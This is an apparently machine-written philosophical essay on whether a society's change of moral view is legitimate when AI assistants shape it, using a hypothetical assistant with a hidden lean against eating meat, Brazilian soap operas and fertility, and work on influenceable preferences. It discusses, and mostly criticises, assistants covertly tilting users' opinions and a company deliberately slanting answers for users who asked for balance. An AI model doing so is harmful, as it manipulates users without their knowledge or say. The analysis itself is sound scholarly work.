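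Judging a model's general way of answering doesn't work when many companies' models share a lean, as in the country with 200 small assistants. If each assistant has 500,000 users and gets about 4,000 of them to change sides in a round of conversations, then 796,000 people still change sides after one company corrects its lean. The companies are now like the Harmless Torturers, so we need Parfit's principle about groups after all. That principle would count against each company once it knew about the others, and published comparisons of several companies' models make it hard for a company to say it didn't know.

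But even then it isn't obvious what one company should do. A torturer can stop pressing the button, but a company has two options. It could remove its own lean, which would barely change the total, or it could add an extra argument for eating meat to offset its competitors' lean. The second option would do more for the country's debate, but it would mean deliberately tilting the answers of users who had asked for balanced ones. If we judge the policy, we should condemn a company that does this, though someone who cares mainly about how the country forms its views might approve.

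Judging the model's general way of answering also leaves out what users do with the replies afterwards. In the opinion-dynamics model, the effect of the same biased editing can shrink or grow as it spreads, depending on how readily people give up their starting opinions, and you can't tell which will happen by inspecting the edits. Someone auditing the policy would also find nothing wrong in the case of Ana's daughter, who gets a balanced answer after the last newspaper has closed.

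An audit also can't show whether the company had any right to set the policy. Two assistants might give identical replies even if a few employees wrote the rules for one, while citizens debated and approved the rules for the other. thezvi objects in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or whose approval a change needs. Publishing the rules helps outsiders criticise them, but it doesn't give users a say in setting them.

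A user may have no complaint about an answer even if she had no say in how the model answers. Readers don't vote on what an encyclopedia contains, and nobody calls its influence on them illegitimate. This is a good argument as long as readers can choose another encyclopedia. It becomes weaker as one company's answers become the main way a country thinks through its moral disagreements, because the company's employees then decide what a fair discussion looks like for people who never agreed to let them.

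In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a small model on those that won broad support. It left out statements that too few people agreed with, such as that AI should be an ordained minister. It also left out statements that divided groups of participants, such as that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, or individual liberty before collective welfare. This is a sensible way to find rules that most people can accept, but it gave the model no instructions from the public on the questions where people disagree, which are the ones where a lean matters most.

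## What would make a whole society's change of moral view legitimate?

Suppose ten years have passed, the country's view of meat has changed, and someone wants to know whether it changed in an acceptable way. She needs a *process-level standard*, a standard for judging how a whole society came to change its views, because no audit of the company will settle the question. There are three main candidates. Under a *conditions standard*, she asks whether people could judge the arguments for themselves throughout the change. Under a *reasons standard*, she asks whether the country moved toward the view that the better reasons supported. Under an *authority standard*, she asks whether whoever set the direction had any right to do so, and whether other people could challenge and correct it.

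### Whether people could still judge

The conditions standard comes from Rawls's worry that fair dealings can erode the circumstances that made them fair. Applying it requires records for the whole ten years, because a country might have lively debate at the beginning and end but change its view mostly in the years between, when there was little debate.

A yearly survey might be a better measure than a count of newspapers and assistants, because a person can use five sources that all agree. The survey would ask people for the best argument on the side they reject, then ask members of that side whether they recognise it as theirs. With 1,000 people a year, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The surveyors would also have to follow some of the same people from year to year, because a national average can't show who changed sides.

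Suppose that in the first year 60 per cent of people who oppose eating meat can give a good argument in favour of it, and in the tenth year only 25 per cent can. The country may have stopped hearing the other side, or the other side's case may have collapsed, as the case for slavery did. Following individuals over time helps to distinguish the two. If most of those who changed their minds could state the opposing case when they changed, and forgot it later, then conditions were probably good enough at the time. If they never could, they had nothing to compare the assistant's answers with. There is no agreed figure for how many people should pass such a survey. Whoever picks one should do so before finding out which side gained, since most of us judge a process less strictly when it went our way.

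Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, points out a condition that this survey would miss. People work out what they value in a vocabulary they share with others. The philosopher Charles Taylor uses the term *strong evaluation* for stepping back from a desire and asking whether it is admirable or base, which nobody can do without words for the difference. Those words have usually changed from the bottom up, as people talked to one another. Monti fears that if chatbots fill public discussion with particular terms, people will find it harder to express new or dissenting views. He adapts C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which someone whose values are rich or still forming adopts an institution's ready-made version and reasons with that instead. For example, a farmer with a complicated sense of what he owes his herd might come to think about it only in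 terms of the welfare scores an assistant mentions.

This is an argument rather than a finding, though researchers could look for the effect by comparing the words in letters, sermons and school essays over the ten years. Monti also reports that the values language models express are erratic and change with the language and the prompt. If so, a steady national drift in vocabulary seems less likely unless a company or government pushes for one. He thinks political actors are increasingly interested in doing so.

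### Whether the country would have followed the opposite lean

A country with excellent newspapers could still drift in the direction its AI assistant leans. Suppose the assistant gives extra arguments against eating meat, and the country moves against it. In an imaginary twin country, the same assistant gives equally good extra arguments for eating meat. If the twin moves as far towards eating meat as the first country moved against it, the assistant's lean set the direction. If both countries come to think that eating meat is wrong, something they have in common set the direction, and the better arguments are a natural candidate. Nobody has run a test like this on a society.

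Most results would fall somewhere between. Let A be the shift against meat in the original country and B the shift against meat in the twin, with B negative if the twin moved the other way. If the influences simply add up, then:

effect of the lean = (A − B) / 2

effect of everything the countries share = (A + B) / 2

If the original country moves 8 points against meat and the twin moves 2 points against it, the lean accounts for 3 points and the shared influences for 5. If the twin instead moves 8 points in favour, the lean accounts for all 8. The shared influences include food prices and moving documentaries as well as good arguments, so a large shared effect is only weak evidence that the country followed reasons, while a small one is stronger evidence that it didn't.

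Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories had nearly this design, because the model argued for a theory with some people and against it with others. The ordinary model raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9. By the formulas above, the direction the researchers chose accounts for 12.4 points and everything else for 0.5. Under the accuracy rule, the model raised belief by 4.8 points or lowered it by 11.2, so the chosen direction accounts for 8 points and everything else for 3.2. The facts mattered a good deal more under this rule, but the researchers' choice of direction still mattered more than twice as much as the facts did. In these conversations, the model was trying to persuade people about claims that are mostly false. On a question like meat, the effect of everything besides direction would probably be smaller.

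A defender of the assistant can object that the twin country proves little about whether Ben responds properly to reasons. In the original country he hears a sound argument that is new to him and gives it weight, and in the twin he gives weight to a different sound argument. He responds properly both times, and he can't respond to arguments he never hears.

That seems right about Ben, but it means that the country's direction depends on whatever decides which arguments get extra room, and the critic can ask whether that deciding factor responds to reasons. In ordinary debate, people tend to drop an argument once their opponents have answered it well, so what gets repeated depends at least loosely on how good it is. The assistant in the example would give the case against meat an extra argument even if every reply to that case had succeeded. A lean that changed with the balance of argument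 would be much easier to defend, though it might no longer count as a lean.

The company could approximate the twin by reversing the lean in some randomly chosen regions and comparing them with the rest. It would have to vary whole regions rather than individual users, because people talk to their neighbours. It would also have to give slanted answers to millions of people who wanted balanced ones. Volunteers could agree to slanted answers in advance, but people who know that an answer is slanted may discount it.

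### Whether anyone could object

Benn and Lazar worried that a few companies have great power over everybody else and don't answer to them. Monti raises a similar concern using Philip Pettit's idea of *domination*, the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices, whether or not one uses it. The subjects of a kind king live under domination because they depend on his staying kind. In Monti's view, a developer that filters out certain political opinions dominates the public because the people affected have no say in the filter. He worries that companies and governments could steer public language "without democratic legitimacy".

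An investigator would look in documents for who wrote the rules for the assistant's answers, who had to approve changes, how many people complained about bias, and how often complaints led to corrections. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the answers were unbiased if nobody could see the bias. A regulator could check whether bias is detectable by asking the company to plant a known bias in a test version and timing how long independent testers take to find it, much as inspectors send fake weapons through airport security.

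It would be absurd to require authorisation for everybody who influences a society's moral views. Nobody authorises novelists or campaigners to change a country's moral views, and a country that licensed its preachers would be worse for it. The requirement makes sense only where other people can't readily respond to the influence. They can respond to a novel, but not to 100 million private conversations.

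Asking who set the direction is also awkward if the lean came out of training by accident. A critic can still ask who was able to correct it, and whether anyone outside the company could have made them.

### A partner who can't be convinced

Monti's larger argument comes from *discourse ethics*, the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone could approve of it as a participant in a practical discussion. The discussion has to actually take place, because one person imagining it may be wrong about what others need, and they have to be able to tell her so.

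Monti concludes that a chatbot can't be a full participant in such a discussion. When a person claims that something is true or right, she relies on experience of a world she shares with her listeners, and they can hold her to account for the claim. A model produces suitable sentences from patterns in what people have written. If its developers ban certain words, Monti argues, it can't contest and revise the ban. He calls such systems *linguistic machines*, meaning that they perform well in conversation without taking part in it as people do. A user who revises her values while talking to one does so by herself, even if it feels like a dialogue.

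Monti doesn't discuss a case like the meat example, but his argument implies that the country's change of view would fall short of legitimacy even if the assistant were perfectly balanced. A hundred million people would each have thought the matter through with a machine, and none of them would have convinced each other of anything.

One reply is that a person reading alone in a library is in a similar position, and few people think that books make moral change suspect. Monti could answer that a book has an author who meant what she wrote and whom others can contradict. But much depends on what people do after they close the app. If Ben takes the assistant's arguments to his brother-in-law, they have the sort of discussion Habermas had in mind, and the assistant has played the same role as the library. In an earlier paper, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), Monti accepted that AI writing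 can support mutual understanding. He added that the people who develop, use and spread these systems share responsibility for disclosing AI authorship and for checking the claims the systems generate.

Some readers will doubt that models are as limited as Monti thinks, since a chatbot will often criticise its own instructions if asked. He would probably reply that it is producing the words of a criticism without believing them. His case about private conversation doesn't depend much on who is right, because even a chatbot with real convictions would be only one participant, and the country would still need its citizens to talk to each other.

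He also thinks that developers could narrow the gap by building systems that explain themselves, for instance by showing which sources most influenced an answer. That would at least treat users as people who are owed an explanation. It might also help them notice that a system favors one side, if its sources usually come from that side.

### Four versions of the meat example

Take the country where nearly everyone asks one assistant in private, and compare the hidden lean with three variations on it.

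| Version | Could people still judge? | Did the shift follow reasons? | Could anyone challenge the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden lean | Poorly | Doubtful | No |
| No lean | Poorly | Probably, among the arguments people had already made | There is no lean to challenge, but the company could add one unnoticed |
| Disclosed lean | Somewhat better | Doubtful if warnings don't work | Yes, if the company has to respond |
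| Lean towards the correct view | Poorly | Only if the lean depends on the arguments | No |

Removing the assistant's lean makes little difference under the conditions standard, because the letters page has closed either way. It makes more difference under the reasons standard, because with no lean to reverse, the twin country would move just as the original did. The remaining problem is that the assistant lacks some arguments, such as those farmers never wrote down.

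Disclosing the lean is an improvement because it makes a challenge possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anything will change. If the company publishes a notice that its answers tend to favour the case against meat, then ignores the farmers who object, those farmers know about the lean but are no better off. The company also can't assume that users will correct for the lean, because warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, though they worked in some others.

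The lean towards the correct view is the hardest to judge. If eating meat really is wrong, the twin country is difficult even to describe, because there may not be equally good arguments for the other side. Calling the lean accurate would be fair if the company gave the case against meat more room because that case is stronger, and would stop if it turned out to be weaker. But if the lean came out of training by chance, the country reached the truth by luck, and the same kind of accident could lead it to the wrong view on the next question. Under the authority standard, being right doesn't help the company much, because it still hasn't asked anybody, like a king who imposes the best possible laws without consulting his subjects.

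In the other imagined country, where rival assistants and farmers' groups argue in public, the same hidden lean would do better on conditions and on the possibility of challenge. It might do no better on the reasons standard if people who know about the lean still shift their views in its direction.

### Soap operas and smaller families

This question is easier to consider with a change that has already happened. Between 1970 and 1991, Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman to 2.9. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent. Brazilians of every class watched the eight o'clock soap opera, or *novela*, and one network, Rede Globo, produced nearly all the novelas.

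La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. Globo's signal spread slowly, reaching 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. To find out whether these small fictional families affected real ones, the researchers compared the change in births after the signal reached an area with the change in areas that did not yet have it, allowing for the national trend and for differences in wealth, schooling and marriage.

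A woman living in an area with the signal was 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. That is 5 per cent of the average, and about the difference that 1.6 more years of schooling would make. Over the 35 years from 15 to 49, it adds up to roughly 0.18 fewer children per woman, or about 6 per cent of the fall from 5.8 to 2.9. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) gives a similar figure of about 7 per cent.

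Several checks suggest that the novelas caused part of the fall. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, births in an area did not drop before Globo arrived, and its arrival in neighbouring areas made no difference. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect either, so television alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's heroines, and in the years just after novelas about upward social mobility. Parents also took baby names from the novelas. The chance that an area's 20 most popular names included that of a main character from that year's novelas was 33 per cent where Globo's signal was available and 8.5 per cent where it wasn't.

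Some doubt remains because Globo reached richer areas first, and the comparison assumes that nothing else that lowers births arrived with the signal. The census also recorded births, not opinions, so these figures don't directly show a change in moral views about family.

Each novela, like each of the meat assistant's replies, looks harmless by itself, because a childless heroine is an ordinary character. The pattern is visible only across many novelas, and La Ferrara and colleagues found it by studying 115 of them, decades after the first ones aired.

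Brazil does badly by the conditions standard. One network had most of the audience, and the military government censored what it showed until the dictatorship ended in 1985. The novelas' effect was strongest in poorer and less educated households, which had the fewest other sources of information. In 2000, 73 per cent of rural adults still had four years of schooling or less. But a woman in a remote town who had only known large families now saw people living differently on television every evening, so the novelas may have given her more to judge with than she had before.

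The evidence is mixed on whether viewers had good reasons for having fewer children. There is no good reason to name a baby after a soap opera character, so the naming pattern suggests imitation. Novelas about heroines with six happy children would probably have raised births, though there were none to test this with. In a focus group reported in the 2008 draft, Brazilian women described families on television as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy. That picture was misleading, because having fewer children doesn't make a family rich. But an example can be a reason, since seeing how another woman lives tells you something about what is possible. The effect was also clearest among women over 25, many of whom already had children and were deciding whether to have more, which looks more like a considered choice than imitation.

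It is hardest to say who set the direction. The military government chose Globo as its partner, subsidised credit for television sets, and handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. But it cared more about populating remote regions than about family planning, which the novelas never explicitly discussed. Some of the writers were in trouble with the regime and used their plots to promote women's independence and criticise traditional values. The families on screen were also small because a novela usually follows four or five of them, and the writers had to keep the number of characters manageable. No viewer had agreed to any of this, and censorship would have made it hard to object.

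La Ferrara and colleagues are interested in whether television could serve development policy, and a government might commission novelas to change how people think about family size. An elected government that did so openly would do better under the authority standard than Globo did, because voters would know whom to hold responsible and could more easily challenge the influence. But if the government meant viewers to copy the characters without thinking, it would do worse than Globo on most accounts of manipulation.

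### Changes people admire

If Brazil's shift to smaller families fails one or two of these standards, many people will conclude that the standards are wrong. *Is the secret to women's liberation in your living room?* describes life-history interviews in Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico. Older people tended to treat men's intimidation and infidelity as normal, while their granddaughters expected much better, and many interviewees credited telenovelas with the change. People can be wrong about what changed them, but few would want to call the granddaughters' expectations illegitimate.

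This problem applies to nearly every moral change that people now admire. When the British campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s, most adults couldn't vote, plantation owners sat in Parliament, and enslaved people had almost no voice. If a standard for the conditions under which moral views change is strict enough to rule out the meat assistant's influence as illegitimate, it seems to rule out abolition too.

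It matters which side the bad conditions helped. Britain's political arrangements in the 1780s favoured the slave owners. If a view wins under conditions that favour its opponents, those conditions can't explain its success, and its arguments become a more likely explanation. The abolitionists can use this defence, but the meat assistant can't, because it leaned towards the side that won. The Brazilian case is mixed, because the ban on advertising contraceptives and the government's wish for a larger population worked against smaller families, while the country's most popular television programmes favoured them.

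The critic can also separate how a view spread from why people hold it now. Anyone today can read the old defences of slavery in a library, and hardly anyone finds them convincing. Even if the original change was unfair, the conviction that slavery is wrong has since survived in much better conditions. For the meat example, this suggests asking whether the country's new view would last if people regularly heard its best opponents.

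### Relative to what?

Another objection is that nobody can say what would have happened without the influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they tried to define mathematically what an AI system should do for a person whose preferences it can change. They say that calling something influence requires an answer to the question "relative to what?" They answer it by comparing the system with a version that does nothing, and asking how the person's preferences would have developed in that case.

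Development that nobody interfered with may still not be good. In one example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this now, but once he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the system to carry on. The same mathematics could describe influence that sounds welcome, such as a system teaching a bored boy to enjoy books. We can't determine from the structure of the case alone which Bob to listen to.

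A country has the same difficulty, since whatever would have shaped its views on meat without the assistant wasn't neutral either. But not all three standards need a neutral starting point. The twin-country standard compares two leans with each other, so the critic doesn't need to know what no lean would look like. She does have to decide that the two sets of extra arguments are equally good. That is a smaller judgement than deciding how much room each side deserves, but people who disagree about meat may disagree about it too. The authority standard requires only that somebody could have objected and got an answer. The objection about neutrality has most force against the conditions standard, because that standard needs a threshold.

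A related complaint is that process-level standards protect whatever people already think, because they test every change of view but no settled view. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues found that always serving the preferences a person had at the start can lock those preferences in. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned what a user named Charlie wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

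They also tried a cautious rule, under which the system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after, would think the result at least as good as having no system. This prevents the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but when the versions disagree strongly, the rule may allow the system to do nothing at all. On moral questions, they nearly always disagree. Ana the meat eater and Ana the vegetarian would not approve the same ten years of conversations, so the rule would never allow a change of mind in either direction.

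Asking the same questions about opinions that haven't changed would correct the bias towards existing views. In a country where most people have always thought that eating meat is fine, few may be able to state the other side's case, and an industry's advertising may have shaped opinion as the assistant's lean does in the example. By the conditions standard, that stability is no better than the drift. In practice, though, researchers and journalists will investigate changes far more often than stable views, so some of that bias would remain in how people used the standards.

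### Manipulation in a healthy debate

So far the worry has been that good conversations can make up a bad process, but the reverse also seems possible. Suppose an animal charity runs an advertisement with shocking footage from a farm abroad and lets viewers assume it was filmed nearby. Ana is horrified and gives up meat that week. Farmers' groups expose the trick, newspapers cover the row, and people argue for months about how local farms treat their animals. In the end the public knows much more than it did and moves somewhat against eating meat.

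In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy* (2012), Jane Mansbridge and seven colleagues propose judging public discussion as a system with a division of labour, in which parts that fall short on their own may still contribute to the whole. Fiercely partisan speech, for instance, may be disrespectful but still bring in people whom a polite discussion would have left out. Owen and Smith describe this idea of a deliberative system as the latest of several turns in the theory of deliberative democracy.

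On this approach, the country's change of view could be sound even though a manipulative act helped start it. The obvious test is whether the country would have ended up in about the same place if the charity had been honest. It probably would have if others exposed the trick quickly and different groups' tricks pushed in different directions, but probably not if nobody could check.

Critics fear that such a view makes excuses too easy. *Deliberative Democracy, More than Deliberation* criticizes theorists for performing "intellectual gymnastics" to show that acts which aren't deliberation make the whole system more deliberative. The charity's director, for example, could defend the advertisement by pointing to the excellent debate that followed.

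He could truthfully say that the debate was excellent, but he misled Ana, and she changed how she lived because of it. She has a justified complaint against him whatever the country learned. The systemic approach helps to assess what an act contributed, but whom it wronged is a separate question, and a critic who uses a process-level standard needs to answer both. Likewise, a user whose beliefs a chatbot had distorted would still have a complaint even if the press were flourishing.

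The director has a further problem if he plans the next advertisement on the same basis. He would be relying on farmers and journalists to correct him, which requires them to be more honest and careful than he is. If every group in the country reasoned as he does, nobody would be left to correct the others.
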